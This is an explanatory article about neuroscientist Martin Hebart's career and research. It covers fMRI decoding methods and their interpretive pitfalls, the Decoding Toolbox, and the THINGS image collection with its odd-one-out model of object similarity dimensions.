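# Martin Hebart: from decoding brain activity to comparing human and AI representations

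## Martin Hebart's career, posts and collaborators

Martin Hebart is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how people recognise objects and make sense of what they see. Hebart is Professor of Computational Cognitive Neuroscience and Quantitative Psychiatry at Justus Liebig University Giessen (JLU) in Hesse, Germany. In 2019, Hebart set up the Vision and Computational Cognition research group at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig. Hebart also co-founded THINGS, a shared collection of object images and the research programme that grew up around it.

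In nearly all of this work, Hebart studies what information a person, a brain region or a computer program holds about an object, and in what form. Vision scientists have often asked the narrower question of how people tell which category an object belongs to. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, *Core representational dimensions of visually-perceived objects*, Hebart objected that this approach "equates vision with assigning labels to the things surrounding us". A person who sees a dog also learns that it is alive, has fur, may bite and resembles a wolf more than a bicycle. On the website of CMBB, the Center for Mind, Brain and Behavior at the universities of Marburg and Giessen, Hebart describes the central idea as a search for latent dimensions, the underlying properties by which people perceive and sort what they see.

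Neuroscientists use the term "representation" for the pattern of brain activity, network activity or judgements by which a system encodes a stimulus and relates it to others. The relations matter as much as the encoding. If a brain region responds to a dog and a wolf in nearly the same way, but quite differently to a bicycle, it represents dogs and wolves as similar, whatever the individual responses look like.

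Hebart mostly uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to study representations in the brain. According to a brochure from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences (2026), fMRI detects small changes in the oxygen content of the blood, from which researchers infer where the brain is active. An fMRI image consists of voxels, small volume elements that each contain many thousands of neurons, so it cannot show the activity of a single cell. Because fMRI is also slow, researchers use magnetoencephalography (MEG) to study timing. MEG records the magnetic fields of active neurons to the millisecond but locates them less precisely.

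The computer programs in this research are mostly deep neural networks, layered systems that learn from examples, which in Hebart's field are usually photographs. Each layer transforms the output of the layer before it, and training adjusts the connections until the network performs its task well, such as naming the object in a picture. Every picture produces a pattern of activity across the network's units. Researchers can treat that pattern as a representation too, which lets them compare networks with brains.

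### From psychology to brain imaging

According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Professor Dr. Martin Hebart*, Hebart began studying psychology at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in 2003 and continued at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich from 2006, with a bachelor's and then a master's degree in neuro-cognitive psychology. In between, Hebart spent part of 2006 as a visiting student with Jason Mattingley at the University of Melbourne.

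In 2008 Hebart moved to the Bernstein Center for Computational Neuroscience in Berlin for a doctorate with John-Dylan Haynes and Tobias Donner. Haynes had helped to establish multivariate decoding, in which researchers train a classifier to predict a stimulus or mental state from activity across many voxels. The method became Hebart's first speciality, and Hebart later worked with Haynes on The Decoding Toolbox, a software package for such analyses. Hebart also taught eleven in-depth courses on the method in Europe, the United States and Australia between 2013 and 2022, according to CMBB's *Curriculum vitae Prof. Dr. Martin N. Hebart*. Scholarships from the Berlin School of Mind and Brain and the German Academic Scholarship Foundation supported the doctorate.

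Hebart received the doctorate from Humboldt University of Berlin in March 2014. By then Hebart had worked for about two years as a research associate with Jan Gläscher at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, and stayed on with Gläscher as a postdoctoral researcher after the degree. Of all Hebart's posts, the one in Hamburg had the least to do with object vision. Hebart and Gläscher studied how serotonin and dopamine, two of the brain's chemical messengers, change how strongly learned signals of reward and punishment influence people's actions.

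Hebart returned to studying objects in 2016, after moving to Bethesda, Maryland, to join Chris Baker at the Laboratory of Brain and Cognition of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). A Feodor Lynen Fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, for researchers from Germany working with a host abroad, helped make the move possible. The foundation lists 1 March 2016 as the start of Hebart's sponsorship and names two hosts, Baker and the psychologist Thomas Wallsten of the University of Maryland. The fellowship covered 2016 and 2017. Hebart also won NIMH's own postdoctoral fellowship in 2016, which ran until 2019.

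At NIMH, Hebart began building large collections of object images and of people's judgements about them. He also developed the second main idea in his work there, which was to describe objects by the dimensions people use to compare them.

### An independent group in Leipzig

Hebart became an independent group leader in Leipzig in November 2019, with a Max Planck Research Group grant. The Max Planck Society, Germany's large organisation for basic research, uses these grants to support early-career scientists. Each grant funds a group with its own staff and research programme for a limited term. CMBB lists the term of Hebart's grant as 2020 to 2025.

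IMPRS NeuroCom's *Prof. Dr Martin Hebart*, a profile for applicants to the Leipzig doctoral school, says the group's researchers collect large sets of behavioural and brain-imaging data before looking for meaningful and highly reproducible patterns in them. They then use deep neural networks to derive testable predictions. Hebart still uses small, carefully controlled experiments, which remain on the list of methods at CMBB, but the large datasets set the group apart.

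In 2022, Hebart won two large grants within months of each other. The first was a Starting Grant of 1.5 million euros over five years from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funding body for basic research. ERC Starting Grants help researchers at the beginning of an independent career build a team. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences announced the award that January in *Outstanding research funded* (2022). Hebart was one of eleven Max Planck scientists to receive a Starting Grant in that round. His project, COREDIM, concerns the core dimensions of visual object representations. The university in Giessen (JLU) now lists the grant among its own, and its *Selected Individual Research* gives the project's term as July 2022 to June 2027.

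### The professorship in Giessen

The second grant came with the chair. It was a Start Professorship from LOEWE, the state of Hesse's research funding programme, and the first that JLU had won. According to TU Darmstadt, these professorships offer up to two million euros over six years to draw promising scientists to Hesse or keep them there. The Hessisches Ministerium für Wissenschaft und Forschung, Kunst und Kultur, the state's science ministry, lists Hebart's funding in its *Bericht* (2024) as 1,963,671 euros for staff and materials, from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2028. Two other Start Professorships in the same report, one in mathematics and one in chemistry, each received about half a million euros less.

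The LOEWE project aims to build a computer model that can predict precisely how the brain will respond to a given image. Hebart's team plans to record brain activity intensively with fMRI and MEG and combine the recordings with current AI models. Researchers could then generate many hypotheses using the model alone and test the promising ones in the scanner. The plan also requires the team to prepare the data and release them to the public.

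Official sources give different years for the start of the professorship. CMBB's English page gives 2020, while its German *Curriculum vitae Prof. Dr. Martin N. Hebart* gives 2022. The later date is much more likely. The Leipzig institute announced the ERC grant in January 2022 without mentioning Giessen, and the biography that accompanied Hebart's talk later that year ends with the Leipzig group and the ERC grant. JLU reported the appointment together with the LOEWE funding, which started in October 2022. The English page gives 2020 for both the Leipzig group and the chair, so the date may simply have been copied from one line to the next. The exact day of the appointment remains uncertain because the ministry gives a date only for the funding.

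The words "Quantitative Psychiatry" in the chair's title reflect its location. DFG's *Professor Dr. Martin Hebart*, an entry in the project database of Germany's main research funder, gives the address as the psychiatry centre of the university hospital. Hebart belongs to the medical faculty and has chaired its doctoral committee since 2024. The ministry describes psychiatry mainly as a future application of his research, since better models of normal vision should help to explain the visual disturbances that some psychiatric patients experience.

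The DFG also lists Hebart as a participating researcher in The Adaptive Mind, a Cluster of Excellence that studies how the mind adjusts to changing conditions. Clusters of Excellence are large research networks at German universities, funded by the federal and state governments. This one is recent and was still preparing its full proposal in November 2024, according to TU Darmstadt's *Support for Cluster of Excellence TAM* (2024). Its funding supports a programme shared by many scientists, unlike the ERC and LOEWE grants, which are personal awards.

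Hebart's Leipzig group seems to have stayed open, although he has a chair in Giessen and the group's Max Planck grant ran only to 2025. In March 2026 the website of the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences still listed Vision and Computational Cognition among its current groups, and in August 2026 its staff directory still listed Hebart as a research group leader. Such directories are often out of date (this one lists Oliver Contier as both "Dr." and a doctoral researcher), and neither page lists the group's funding after 2025. Leipzig and Giessen have become closely linked, with nine doctoral and postdoctoral researchers listed in the directory as joint appointments.

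### Collaborators and doctoral researchers

Several of Hebart's collaborations have continued after he left the posts where they began, most clearly the one with Baker. The page *Martin N. Hebart, Ph.D* on Neurotree, an online family tree of neuroscientists and their students, lists papers the two published together in 2023 and 2024, years after Hebart left Bethesda. The papers are about which features make an object memorable, how the brain's response to an object's properties changes over time, and where in the visual system those properties are represented.

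During his NIMH years, Hebart also worked with Charles Zheng and Francisco Pereira, who brought expertise in machine learning. Together with Baker, they developed a model that turns many simple similarity judgements into a short list of interpretable dimensions. Zheng and Pereira also co-authored the 2020 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* that made the approach widely known. Much of the Leipzig group's later work is based on that model.

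Hebart worked with Radoslaw Cichy, a neuroscientist at Freie Universität Berlin, on why people recognise a line drawing almost as easily as a photograph, although the drawing lacks colour, texture and shading. Johannes Singer, a doctoral researcher in both the Leipzig group and Cichy's university, led this work. One paper tracked the brain's responses to photographs and drawings over time and across regions. Another, with the postdoctoral researcher Katja Seeliger, examined the same question in people and deep neural networks.

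Most of the group's members on an earlier Max Planck Institute staff list were doctoral researchers, among them Contier, Philipp Kaniuth, Florian Mahner, Lukas Muttenthaler and Johannes Roth. In a 2024 paper with Baker and Hebart, Contier used fMRI to trace where the visual system carries information about the behavioural dimensions, the properties that people rely on when they compare objects.

Mahner and Muttenthaler worked on neural networks. Muttenthaler, who was also based at Technische Universität Berlin, wrote software with Hebart that extracts a deep neural network's activity for any set of images, a routine step that each laboratory had previously programmed for itself. Mahner led the study that applied the method for finding human dimensions to a network, with Muttenthaler and Hebart among the co-authors, so that the network's dimensions could be compared with the human ones one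 by one.

Researchers often compare two systems by checking whether they treat the same pairs of objects as similar, usually giving every feature of a model equal weight. Kaniuth and Hebart developed a version of this measure that learns from data how much weight to give each feature, which lets a model fit human judgements or brain activity more closely. Roth, who joined in 2021, has worked on brain imaging. With Hebart and others, Roth took part in a 2024 study of the ventral visual pathway, the chain of regions along the underside of the brain that supports object recognition. They studied how much information the pathway carries about an individual image, beyond the category of the object in it.

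## What decoding brain activity can and cannot show

Multivariate decoding, Hebart's first speciality, uses a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. The classifier is trained on brain activity recorded under different experimental conditions, such as viewing different pictures. If it then labels new samples more accurately than chance, the activity carries information about the condition.

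An older method, univariate analysis, tests each voxel separately to see whether it responds reliably more strongly in one condition than in the other. This works well when a whole region becomes more active. It can miss a difference that is spread thinly over many voxels, or one in which some voxels become more active and their neighbours less active, so the region's average stays the same. Decoding can pick up such differences because the classifier combines the responses of all the voxels.

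Researchers using the two methods also interpret a region's activity differently. Course slides from NIMH (2018) give the example of a region that responds to all fruit except oranges. On the classical view, the region is involved in processing every fruit except oranges. On the decoding view, it carries information about oranges, because its lack of response distinguishes them from other fruit.

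### The steps of a decoding analysis

Hebart, Görgen and Haynes (2015) explain the procedure in *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* with an example in which participants press a left or a right button. Suppose a participant does this many times in each of six runs (uninterrupted stretches of scanning). The researcher first estimates how strongly each voxel responded to left and to right presses in each run. This gives twelve patterns, six per button. If the analysis includes 250 voxels, each pattern is a list of 250 numbers.

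A linear classifier, the usual choice, assigns a weight to every voxel. It multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight, adds up the results and outputs "left" or "right" depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. During training, the program searches for weights that separate the labelled patterns.

With 250 voxels and only a dozen patterns, a classifier will almost always find a way to separate the patterns, even if the differences between them are accidental. Success on the training data therefore proves very little. Researchers use cross-validation to address this. They train the classifier on five runs, test it on the sixth, and repeat until every run has served once as the test. They keep each run whole because measurements taken close together in time resemble each other, and splitting them between training and test data could inflate the accuracy.

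That participant's result is the average accuracy over the six tests. Guessing between two equally frequent conditions would give 50%. If accuracy is reliably above 50% across a group of participants, the researcher concludes that the patterns carry information about the button. An accuracy of 55% can be enough to show this, though it would be of little use for controlling a prosthetic hand.

Researchers often use a "searchlight" to find where in the brain the information lies. They run the whole analysis on a small sphere of voxels, store the accuracy at its centre, and repeat this for each voxel to build a map of accuracy across the brain.

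### Remembered images and visual choices

Two experiments from Hebart's doctoral years show what the method added. In the first, published in 2012, Thomas Christophel, Hebart and Haynes studied where the brain stores an image a person is holding in mind. Many areas become more active during this task, including parts of the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. However, an area may be more active because it stores the image or because it supports the effort of remembering. The team therefore looked for areas where the pattern of activity depended on which image the person remembered.

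Each of the 17 participants in the final sample worked with four images made of random coloured patches, which are hard to put into words. On each trial they saw two of the images, then a cue indicated which one to remember. After a 12-second delay, they judged which of two new images was more like the remembered one, and were right 77% of the time. The researchers trained classifiers on three scanning runs and tested them on the fourth. They could decode the remembered image from early visual cortex and from posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, but could not decode the other image shown on the trial. The decoded signal is therefore unlikely to be a lingering trace of what had been on the screen.

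Christophel and colleagues detected no information about the image in the areas whose overall activity rose during the delay, or in two prefrontal locations they had selected from earlier studies. They did not rule out storage in prefrontal cortex, since a more sensitive method might find it.

The other experiment was about decisions. When people always report a choice with the same movement, researchers cannot distinguish brain activity that reflects the choice from activity that prepares the movement. Hebart, Donner and Haynes (2012), in *Human visual and parietal cortex encode visual choices independent of motor plans*, asked participants to judge the direction of moving dots, and told them how to report their choice only after the dots disappeared. The team could predict the choices from activity in early visual and inferior parietal cortex. This worked even when the dots had no common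 direction, so the classifier cannot just have detected the motion on the screen. Visual cortex carried most of the information about choices when the motion was strong, while the information in parietal cortex decreased as the motion became stronger.

Even when an experiment separates a choice from a particular button press, the choice may still be linked to movement. In *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025), participants knew in advance that they would respond with the right hand, but not which button they would press. The researchers could decode decisions from parietal cortex and from premotor areas, which help prepare movements.

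### The Decoding Toolbox

At the time, many laboratories wrote their own decoding programs from scratch. According to Hebart and colleagues, this took time and made errors more likely, because a setting left over from one analysis could spoil the next without producing an error message. Their toolbox, written for the programming environment Matlab, reads the experimental design from SPM, a common program for analysing fMRI data. A user can then run a complete searchlight analysis with one line of code. On a laptop of the time, around 120,000 searchlights took about three minutes.

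The software keeps training and test data apart, checks for common mistakes and draws a diagram of which data it uses at each step. It also reports more than the average accuracy. An average accuracy of 75% can mean that the classifier labels each condition correctly three times out of four, or that it is always right about one condition and at chance on the other.

About a dozen publications had used earlier versions by the time the paper came out. Other researchers used it to study quite different questions, including how people switch between tasks (*Role of the Default Mode Network in Cognitive Transitions*, 2018) and how the brain encodes rules for sounds and images (*Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, 2025).

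### Prediction and interpretation

After helping to make decoding easy to use, Hebart wrote at length about the risk of misinterpreting it. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, argue that researchers use decoding for two purposes, prediction and interpretation, and often confuse them. For prediction, such as diagnosing a disease or controlling a computer with brain signals, only accuracy matters, so any consistent clue will do. For interpretation, researchers want to learn what a brain region does, so they need to know where the accuracy comes from.

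Their example is a 2006 competition in Pittsburgh in which teams used fMRI data to predict how people had rated segments of a film. The winners were data scientists who acknowledged that they had known little about the brain. Many of the voxels their classifier used were in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and other places where scans mostly pick up bodily noise. The predictions were excellent, but they may have depended on head movements and changes in physiological noise. The following year, the organisers added a separate prize for contributions to neuroscience.

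Even when all the voxels lie in brain tissue, a classifier's weights can mislead. Imagine two voxels, A and B, and two stimuli, coded as +1 and −1. Voxel A's activity is the stimulus code plus a large random fluctuation. Voxel B shows the same fluctuation and nothing else. Four trials might look like this:

| Stimulus | Shared noise | Voxel A | Voxel B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | +1 |
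| +1 | −12 | −11 | −12 | +1 |
| −1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| −1 | −7 | −8 | −7 | −1 |

If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, guessing the stimulus from the sign of voxel A is right about 54% of the time. Guessing from voxel B alone is right 50% of the time, which is chance. Subtracting B from A removes the noise and raises accuracy to 100%. The best classifier therefore gives A a weight of +1 and B a weight of −1, and a map of the sizes of these weights would show the two voxels as equally important. A researcher who read the map as showing where the brain encodes the stimulus would wrongly conclude that B encodes it.

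Hebart and colleagues describe the weights as a filter that extracts the signal and suppresses correlated noise. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data corrects them, turning the filter back into a map of the signal. The covariance is a table of how much each voxel varies and how the voxels vary together. In the example, A has a variance of 101, B has a variance of 100, and their covariance is 100. The corrected value for A is 101 − 100 = 1, and for B it is 100 − 100 = 0.

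In a univariate analysis, the signal is the difference between the average responses in two conditions, and variation around those averages is noise. For a classifier, the signal is anything that helps separate the conditions, including a difference in variability. Suppose a voxel's responses have the same average in both conditions but cluster tightly in the first and scatter widely in the second. A boundary just beside the tight cluster correctly classifies nearly all of the first condition's responses and almost half of the second's, for an accuracy of up to about 75%. The difference in variability could reflect something real about how neurons work, or it could come from breathing, head movement or the experimental setup.

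Hebart and Baker concluded that researchers who want to interpret brain activity should in many cases consider replacing decoding with related methods. These methods measure the distance between average patterns and make more explicit assumptions about what counts as signal. Hebart and Baker still saw a place for decoding, partly because it can detect differences that those methods can miss. *Testing for interactions in multivariate data* describes decoding as the dominant multivariate approach for MEG and EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp.

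### Does decodable mean represented?

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that decoding X from a brain region does not by itself show that the region represents X. Many researchers assume it does, and the paper calls this assumption the "decoder's dictum". The conclusion requires at least that the decoding accuracy comes from X itself and that the classifier relies on the same information about X that the neurons encode. If "represents" also implies that the brain uses the information, that needs separate evidence.

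Confounds can make a region appear to encode the variable being decoded when it does not. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that common decoding analyses are affected by confounds that a classical univariate group analysis removes. For example, if participants apply two rules, half may find the first rule harder and half the second. A region that responds only to difficulty will then be more active for the first rule in some people and for the second in others. A univariate group analysis averages these differences, which tend to cancel out. Decoding accuracy does not reflect the direction of the difference, so the classifier can separate the rules in every participant. The group average therefore stays above chance, and the region appears to encode the rule. In a reply to the paper, Woolgar, Golland and Bode also attributed the problem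 to this loss of direction.

Todd and colleagues suggested that such confounds might explain some cases where decoding found an effect and the classical method did not. In a passage quoted by Discover, they accepted that a region's activity can predict a behaviour, and limited their concern to claims about what the region represents.

### Running the same analysis on control data

Hebart also contributed to a practical response, *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017). The paper starts with an experiment that looks sound. Each of its four runs has one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two, to prevent the order from affecting the result. Suppose the brain does not distinguish A from B, and the measured activity is always 10 on the first trial of a run and 20 on the second. Both conditions then average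 15, and a standard *t*-test correctly finds no difference.

Cross-validation instead gives an accuracy of 0%. When a run in which A came first is left out, A has the values 10, 20 and 20 in the three remaining runs, and B has 20, 10 and 10. The classifier learns that high values mean A. In the left-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same thing happens whichever run is left out, because removing one run from the balanced experiment leaves the order unbalanced in the other three.

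The usual check, such as a *t*-test on reaction times, would not have found the problem. If reaction times also depended only on trial order, the test would again find no difference. Görgen and colleagues therefore propose running exactly the same analysis on other data as on the brain data: design variables such as trial number, control measurements such as reaction times, and random numbers that contain no effect. In the example, trial number and reaction times both give 0%, which points to trial order as the cause. Leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, brings the result to 50%.

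They also tried the approach on real scans from 17 people, who had pressed a left button 12 times per run and a right button three times. In their first analysis, they found information about the button across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press, which was too early for the blood response to show it. When they ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers, 33% gave significant results instead of the expected 5%. Averages over three trials vary more than averages over 12, and the classifier had used this difference to tell the buttons apart. With equal numbers of trials, the rate fell to 5.4%. In the brain data, the early effect disappeared and the later one was confined to motor and sensory regions, as expected.

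The authors say this is not a general solution. It can reveal a problem without explaining it, and it offers little protection against a confound that nobody thought to measure or simulate. Changing methods does not remove the need for such checks. The distance measures that Hebart and Baker recommended cope better with unequal variability, but their cross-validated forms fail in the trial-order example, as decoding does.

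### What the classifier uses and what the brain uses

Even when an experiment has no confounds, it can be unclear what information a classifier relies on. Ritchie and colleagues illustrate this with the primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to the orientation of lines and edges, and those with similar preferences sit together in narrow columns. Classifiers can decode orientation from this area very well, although fMRI voxels are too coarse to show the columns properly. Some researchers think this works because each voxel happens to contain slightly more columns of one preference than another. Others point to larger biases in how the area maps the visual field, or to responses at the edges of the stimulus. So even in one of the best understood parts of the brain, scientists do not know whether the classifier uses the neurons' code for orientation.

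Ranking brain areas by decoding accuracy can even get their specialisation backwards. Researchers can decode the direction of motion more accurately from primary visual cortex than from an area called MT+, although most neurons in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

If a linear classifier can extract information from a region's activity, other parts of the brain might be able to use that information too, because the classifier only computes a weighted sum, which a neuron could plausibly do with its inputs. But decoding alone does not show that the brain uses the information. As Hebart and Baker define "information", its presence in a region does not imply that the region passes it on or that it affects behaviour. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) note that researchers can test for use by changing the activity and observing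 what happens to behaviour.

Later work on visual memory shows why the distinction matters. Christophel, Hebart and Haynes had decoded remembered images from both visual and parietal cortex. Bettencourt and Xu (2015), in *Decoding the content of visual short-term memory under distraction*, varied whether distracting images appeared during the delay and whether participants could expect them. Decoding accuracy in a parietal area closely followed how well participants remembered, while accuracy in visual cortex did not. They concluded that the parietal area has the central role in storage. This link to memory performance is stronger evidence than decodability alone, though it is still a correlation. It also doesn't mean that visual cortex holds no memory information. Xu (2025), in *Transformed Visual Working Memory Representations in Human Occipitotemporal and Posterior Parietal Cortices*,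 again found strong memory representations in both regions.

Decoding has a further limit for Hebart's later questions about objects. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* describes decoding performance as an omnibus test, which can show that a model works as a whole but not which of its variables contribute. Suppose a classifier can tell cars from chairs using activity in a brain region. Cars and chairs differ in size, material, shape, use and where people find them, and any of these differences might be enough for the classifier to succeed. The researcher could train a separate classifier for each property, but would have to think of each one beforehand. Many properties also occur together. Animals tend to have more rounded outlines than tools, so a classifier might separate animals from tools in a region that responds only to roundness. Even many successful classifiers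 would not show how many properties the region's responses depend on, or which of them make two objects similar.

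## Finding the dimensions people use to compare objects

At NIMH, Hebart and colleagues looked for a way to derive the list of properties from people's behaviour instead of drawing it up beforehand. They showed participants many combinations of objects, recorded which ones the participants judged to be alike, and worked out which properties best explained the judgements.

The dimensions a study finds depend on which objects people see. If half the pictures show animals and half show tools, that difference will dominate the judgements simply because the researcher chose the pictures that way. Earlier studies often used small sets. The similarity judgements in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, for example, came from 16 volunteers and 92 pictures of objects on a grey background. According to *THINGSplus*, choosing stimuli by hand takes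 a lot of work and risks a limited, unrepresentative selection. Computer science had large image collections, but many of their pictures were too small for experiments. ImageNet, one of the best known, also has a great many dogs but no category for people.

### Choosing the objects

In *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) started from a list of about 40,000 American English words and two-word expressions that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). They kept the nouns that scored at least 4, which left 8,671. They then removed words by hand if the thing could not be clearly shown in a photograph or identified from one. They also excluded several groups of words, such as places ("garden"), people in particular roles ("doctor") and objects that carry text ("newspaper"). This left 3,397 words.

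The team used WordNet, a database of English word meanings, to split words such as "bat" into separate concepts (the animal and the sports item) and to merge synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa". That gave 3,228 concepts. They then showed a photograph of each one to at least ten people online and asked them to name it. They dropped 1,374 concepts, mostly because people used a broader word (calling a blue jay a "bird") or gave inconsistent names. This left 1,854 concepts, from aardvark to zucchini.

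The team collected at least 12 web photographs with natural backgrounds for each concept, 26,107 in all. This procedure is much more systematic than picking objects by hand, but the exclusions still reflect the team's view of what counts as an object. The concepts also reflect American English, so starting from another language might produce a different list.

### The odd-one-out task and its model

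In the odd-one-out task, a person sees unlabeled photographs of three objects and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The person does not have to name a property or rate similarity on a scale.

The third object provides context that can change which properties matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), with Hebart as last author, gives the example of a tomato. People may pair it with milk if the third object is a table, because tomatoes and milk are both food. If the other objects are a lipstick and a rock, they may pair it with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

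The paper's model gives every object a score of zero or more on each of a set of dimensions. To find the similarity of two objects, it multiplies their scores on each dimension and adds up the results, a calculation known as the dot product. Here is an invented example with three dimensions:

| Object | Animal | Furniture | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Elephant | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair | 0 | 2 | 1 |

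The similarity of dog and elephant is (2 × 2) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 4. Dog and chair have a similarity of 1 because both are brown, and elephant and chair have a similarity of 0.

People do not always agree, so the model predicts probabilities. The chance that someone judges a pair to be the most alike is exp(similarity) for that pair, divided by the sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs. Here exp(*s*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*. For dog and elephant, this gives:

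exp(4) / [exp(4) + exp(1) + exp(0)] = 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1) ≈ 0.94

The chair is therefore the odd one out with a probability of about 0.94. If the elephant is replaced with a blue car that scores zero on all three dimensions, the dog and chair still have a similarity of only 1, but they are now the best match, with a probability of 0.58.

In the real analysis, the computer starts with random scores and adjusts them until the model gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Researchers don't specify the dimensions in advance, but add names such as "animal" afterwards.

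### What makes the dimensions readable

A model can predict choices well even if nobody can interpret its dimensions. If each object is a point whose coordinates are its scores, rotating all the points together leaves every dot product unchanged. A rotated version of the table above would therefore make the same predictions, but its first dimension might mix animal, furniture and brown.

Requiring scores of zero or more rules out most of these rotations. It also means a dimension can make two objects more similar only if both have the property. If negative scores were allowed, a chair and a hammer that each scored −2 on "animal" would gain 4 points of similarity just because neither is an animal.

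The model also favours sparse solutions, in which most scores are at or near zero, by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of all the scores. An object therefore gets a high score on a dimension only if this improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. A dimension is easier to name when only certain objects score highly on it than when every object has a nonzero score.

The constraints make the results fairly repeatable. Zheng and colleagues ran the analysis 12 times from different random starting points and got between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 of them had a close match in any other run. The rest depended more on the starting point.

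### Testing the 49 dimensions

Hebart, Zheng, Pereira and Baker published the full study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. They collected 1.46 million judgements from around 5,000 online participants, as Riesenhuber explains in the commentary *How the mind sees the world* (2020). That was only 0.14% of the more than one billion possible triplets. The model began with 90 dimensions, and 49 remained after the team discarded those with very low scores.

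No model can predict every answer, because people disagree. If 70% of people choose the same odd one out in a triplet, even a model that always picks the majority answer will be right only 70% of the time. The average of this figure over many triplets is the noise ceiling, the best accuracy any model could achieve. Zheng and colleagues estimated it by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 new triplets. After they removed unreliable responses, the ceiling was 67.3%. Their model reached 63.7%, about nine-tenths of the way from guessing (33.3%) to the ceiling. The best predictions from descriptions of the same objects derived from large text collections were 49% accurate.

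A harder test used 48 objects from 48 different categories, so that no triplet contained two animals or two vehicles. The team retrained the model without any triplet that included two or more of these objects. Its predicted similarities still correlated at 0.90 with those measured from people's choices.

Researchers can read meaning into almost any group of pictures, so good predictions do not show that the names of the dimensions are right. Hebart and colleagues therefore asked other people to label the dimensions, who gave most of them consistent labels, such as "food-related" or "red". In another test, participants saw only example images with high and low scores on a dimension and placed other objects along it. The team could use these ratings to predict how similar people would find pairs of objects. This is stronger evidence than the labels, because participants could grasp a dimension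 without being given a word for it.

A short label can leave out some of the properties that a dimension combines. A later version of the model has a dimension called "bug-related/non-mammalian/disgusting". If a researcher shortens this to "bugs" and finds a brain region that responds to the dimension, the region might be responding to disgust.

### How many dimensions are there?

The model has 49 dimensions, but Riesenhuber notes that between six and eleven per object were enough for 95–99% of its performance, and which ones matter differs from object to object. The total also depends on the method. In the original model, researchers choose a cut-off below which they discard a dimension. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022), which Hebart co-authored, replaced this with a Bayesian approach that estimates how uncertain each score is. It keeps a dimension only if more than five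 objects have scores clearly above zero. It also starts by assuming a different distribution of scores, with a narrow "spike" around zero for properties an object lacks and a wide "slab" of possible values for those it has.

With the full dataset, VICE predicted choices about as accurately as the older model (63.8% against 63.7%). However, it needed an average of 44 dimensions instead of 52, and more of them reappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis (87% against 81%). VICE's advantage was much larger when the team used only 5% of the training judgements. The older model was then barely better than guessing, while VICE still performed well, which matters for laboratories that cannot collect a million judgements.

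Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, expanded the behavioural data to 4.70 million judgements from 12,340 people. They had predicted from the smaller dataset that the original method would find about 66.5 dimensions at this size, and it found 66. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as "plant-related" and "green". Overall accuracy did not improve, but the larger model better predicted similarities within a category, such as between different animals, in seven of eight comparisons with other researchers' ratings.

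In *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025) question whether there are only 66 dimensions. They reanalysed THINGS-data and found that the variation across the 66 dimensions falls off gradually, with no clear point beyond which dimensions stop mattering. They expect a model without the sparseness and non-negativity constraints would yield many more. In the brain data, they detected reliable signals along roughly a thousand dimensions.

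Gauthaman and Bonner's point about behaviour is still a prediction. They also count every independent direction in which responses vary reliably, whether or not anyone could name it, while Hebart's model is designed to find a short list of dimensions that people can understand. The figure of 66 is best read as the number of dimensions this model needs to describe these judgements, not the number in the human mind.

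### Averages, words and pictures

The model also combines everyone's answers, which hides differences between people. Hebart and colleagues measured these differences by showing some participants the same triplet twice. Participants gave the same answer about 86% of the time, compared with a noise ceiling of about 68% across people. The 86% figure may be too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and participants may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the apparent noise probably reflects stable differences between individuals. When the model comes close to the ceiling, it predicts the answers of people in general almost as well as possible, but it could still fall well short of the best possible prediction for one person. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly note that a chef's expertise may lead them to group foods differently from other people.

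The dimensions may also depend on the pictures, because the odd-one-out judgements used only one photograph per concept. A high score for "red" may describe the photograph more than the object. Stoinski, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* by giving people words instead. They found 50 dimensions from 1.3 million judgements of 1,388 nouns, and the similarities between objects correlated at 0.83 with those from pictures. Many dimensions related to meaning appeared in both, but the words produced only a few visual dimensions, all related to shape and none to colour or texture. Much of the structure therefore does not depend on the particular photographs, although most of the visual dimensions seem to need some picture.

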